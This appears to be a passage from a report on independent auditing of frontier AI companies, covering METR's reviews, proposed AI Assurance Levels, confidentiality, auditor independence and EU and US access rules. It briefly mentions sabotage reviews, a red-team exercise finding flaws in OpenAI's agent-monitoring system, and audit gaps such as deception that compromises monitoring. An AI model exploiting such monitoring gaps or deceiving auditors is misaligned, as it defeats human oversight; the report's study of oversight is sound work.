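| Reviews of the reports on Opus 4.6 | Review of an argument | Time-horizon tests, counts of cheating and early results from other tests | The reports, survey details and answers to questions |
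| Frontier Risk Report | New measurement | Benchmarks, open-ended tasks and experiments on reasoning | Models, and information about training, use, monitoring and incidents |
| Hugging Face investigation | Reconstruction from logs | The count of agents, the timeline and the account of their motives | The logs, the dates and explanations of how the systems worked |

Reviewing an argument can show that its conclusion does not follow from the evidence, as METR showed with the survey, but not that the evidence is accurate. Neither sabotage review describes METR repeating one of Anthropic's own experiments, and METR learned of the flaw in the experiment on hidden side tasks only because Anthropic disclosed it.

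Reviewers don't have to rely on a company's claims about anything they measure themselves. METR could test what the companies' internal models were able to do without trusting the companies' scores, but it could not test how the companies had trained those models.

The Hugging Face investigation comes closest to an independent reconstruction. OpenAI wrote its own account of the incident, which METR did not see before publication. The two accounts were still not independent, because both used OpenAI's records and OpenAI had drawn on METR's findings. METR also reconstructed a series of events rather than a risk estimate. In October, it recalculated Anthropic's capability index, but that is only one of the many figures that might go into such an estimate.

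### Four levels of access

METR negotiated different terms for each review, so readers have to check those terms to see how much the review could have found. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels that would show this directly. At higher levels, auditors get more access and have to take fewer company statements on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could do | What they could still miss |
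|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; the model with its safety filters on or off; some private documents | Run their own tests and interview key staff | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Months; samples of training and testing logs, records of computing use, safety documents and past incidents | Repeat a sample of the company's tests; confirm that the model they audited is the one in use | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
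| 3: high | Several years; full access to models, training data and safety communications | Follow major training runs and releases as they happen | Deception that also compromises the monitoring |
| 4: very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | Detect active deception and test hardware for tampering | Completely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues rated the best existing practice as level 1. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for all developers of the most advanced AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They expected level 2 to be feasible by mid-2026. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, if people invested heavily in the necessary tools.

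The Frontier Risk Report seems to fall between the first two levels. METR looked at companies as a whole and saw information about their past incidents, as level 2 requires. But it assessed only one month and relied on company statements for some important facts.

At Level 2, auditors would begin to re-derive the company's results routinely, and how much that achieves depends on the sample size. Suppose a company has run 200 tests and misreported 10. Auditors who repeat 20 tests chosen at random have about a 66 percent chance of including at least one misreported result. If the company has misreported only one, the chance is 10 percent. Auditors could improve those odds by concentrating on the tests that matter most to the conclusion, as the NRC wanted nuclear plants to do with missing documents.

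### Secrecy, security, cost and independence

One reason for companies to limit access is that details of how a model was trained are valuable to competitors. METR judged that Anthropic's redactions were mostly reasonable. But a reviewer who agrees to keep secrets may be unable to use them in a warning. In *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR tells staff not to base comments about AI companies on private information. It also restricts knowledge of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to them by codename.

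If reviewers test a model through the company's own service, the company can see their questions and might train later models on them. If the company hands over the model's parameters instead, it risks losing its most valuable property. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial of a system meant to keep both the questions and the parameters secret. Researchers led by Andrew Trask of OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy technology, used it to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. That was the fastest and cheapest model in its family, so the trial does not show that the system would work for the largest models. A system for asking a model secret questions also would not help a reviewer who needs training records.

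Security is a related worry, because every organisation that holds a company's secrets is another target for thieves. METR's *Updates* discloses two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models. In the other, attackers systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Working on the company's premises, as the Hugging Face investigators did, reduces the risk, but it also lets the company control when reviewers can see the data.

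Cost is a weaker objection, at least for the largest companies. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 audit, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. The NRC expected to pay about as much as that last figure to keep its SPAR models as a standing check. The audit estimates are uncertain, and computing can add a lot to them. METR used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing services in its six-day investigation. Finding qualified people may be harder than finding the money, since the same few organisations do much of this work.

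The hardest problem is independence, because an auditor that depends on a company for fees or access has a reason to be lenient. METR has dealt with the dependence on fees. Its *Featured Research* says that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies provide free access and computing. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

Reviewers funded by donors still depend on companies for access. In its report on the Hugging Face incident, METR said it knew that treating companies harshly might discourage them from inviting investigators in future, and that this had affected its judgment calls during drafting and redaction. METR stood by its conclusions, but a reviewer with a legal right of entry might have written a different report.

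Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and the companies they audit. From level 3 upwards, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. They also propose a body to supervise the auditors. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have both experience of auditing and an interest in its growth.

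### Legal rights and promises

In the European Union, regulators can now examine some AI models without the company's invitation. Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and other information from companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the documents are not enough to judge whether the company is complying, or if it needs to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Commission can request access through the company's programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

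These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An evaluation under Article 92 could therefore go ahead against a company's wishes, unlike any of METR's. However, the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the EU market, and it is less certain how far it applies to models that a company uses only inside its own laboratories. The Frontier Risk Report dealt with these internal models.

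American rules on access are weaker. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It does not itself require developers to give evaluators access. The White House accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026 provides for an external auditor, along with internal controls and a board committee, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

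On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company. He committed Anthropic to doing so regardless of what its competitors did, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

METR's list of publications up to 23 November includes no announcement of a permanent placement at either company. On 22 October, METR published an exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR had published a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in March, before Amodei made his promise.

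Anthropic's rules provide another way to bring in reviewers. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in choosing its directors, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so when he wrote. METR still published reviews of two parts of that report, on 20 October and 5 November.
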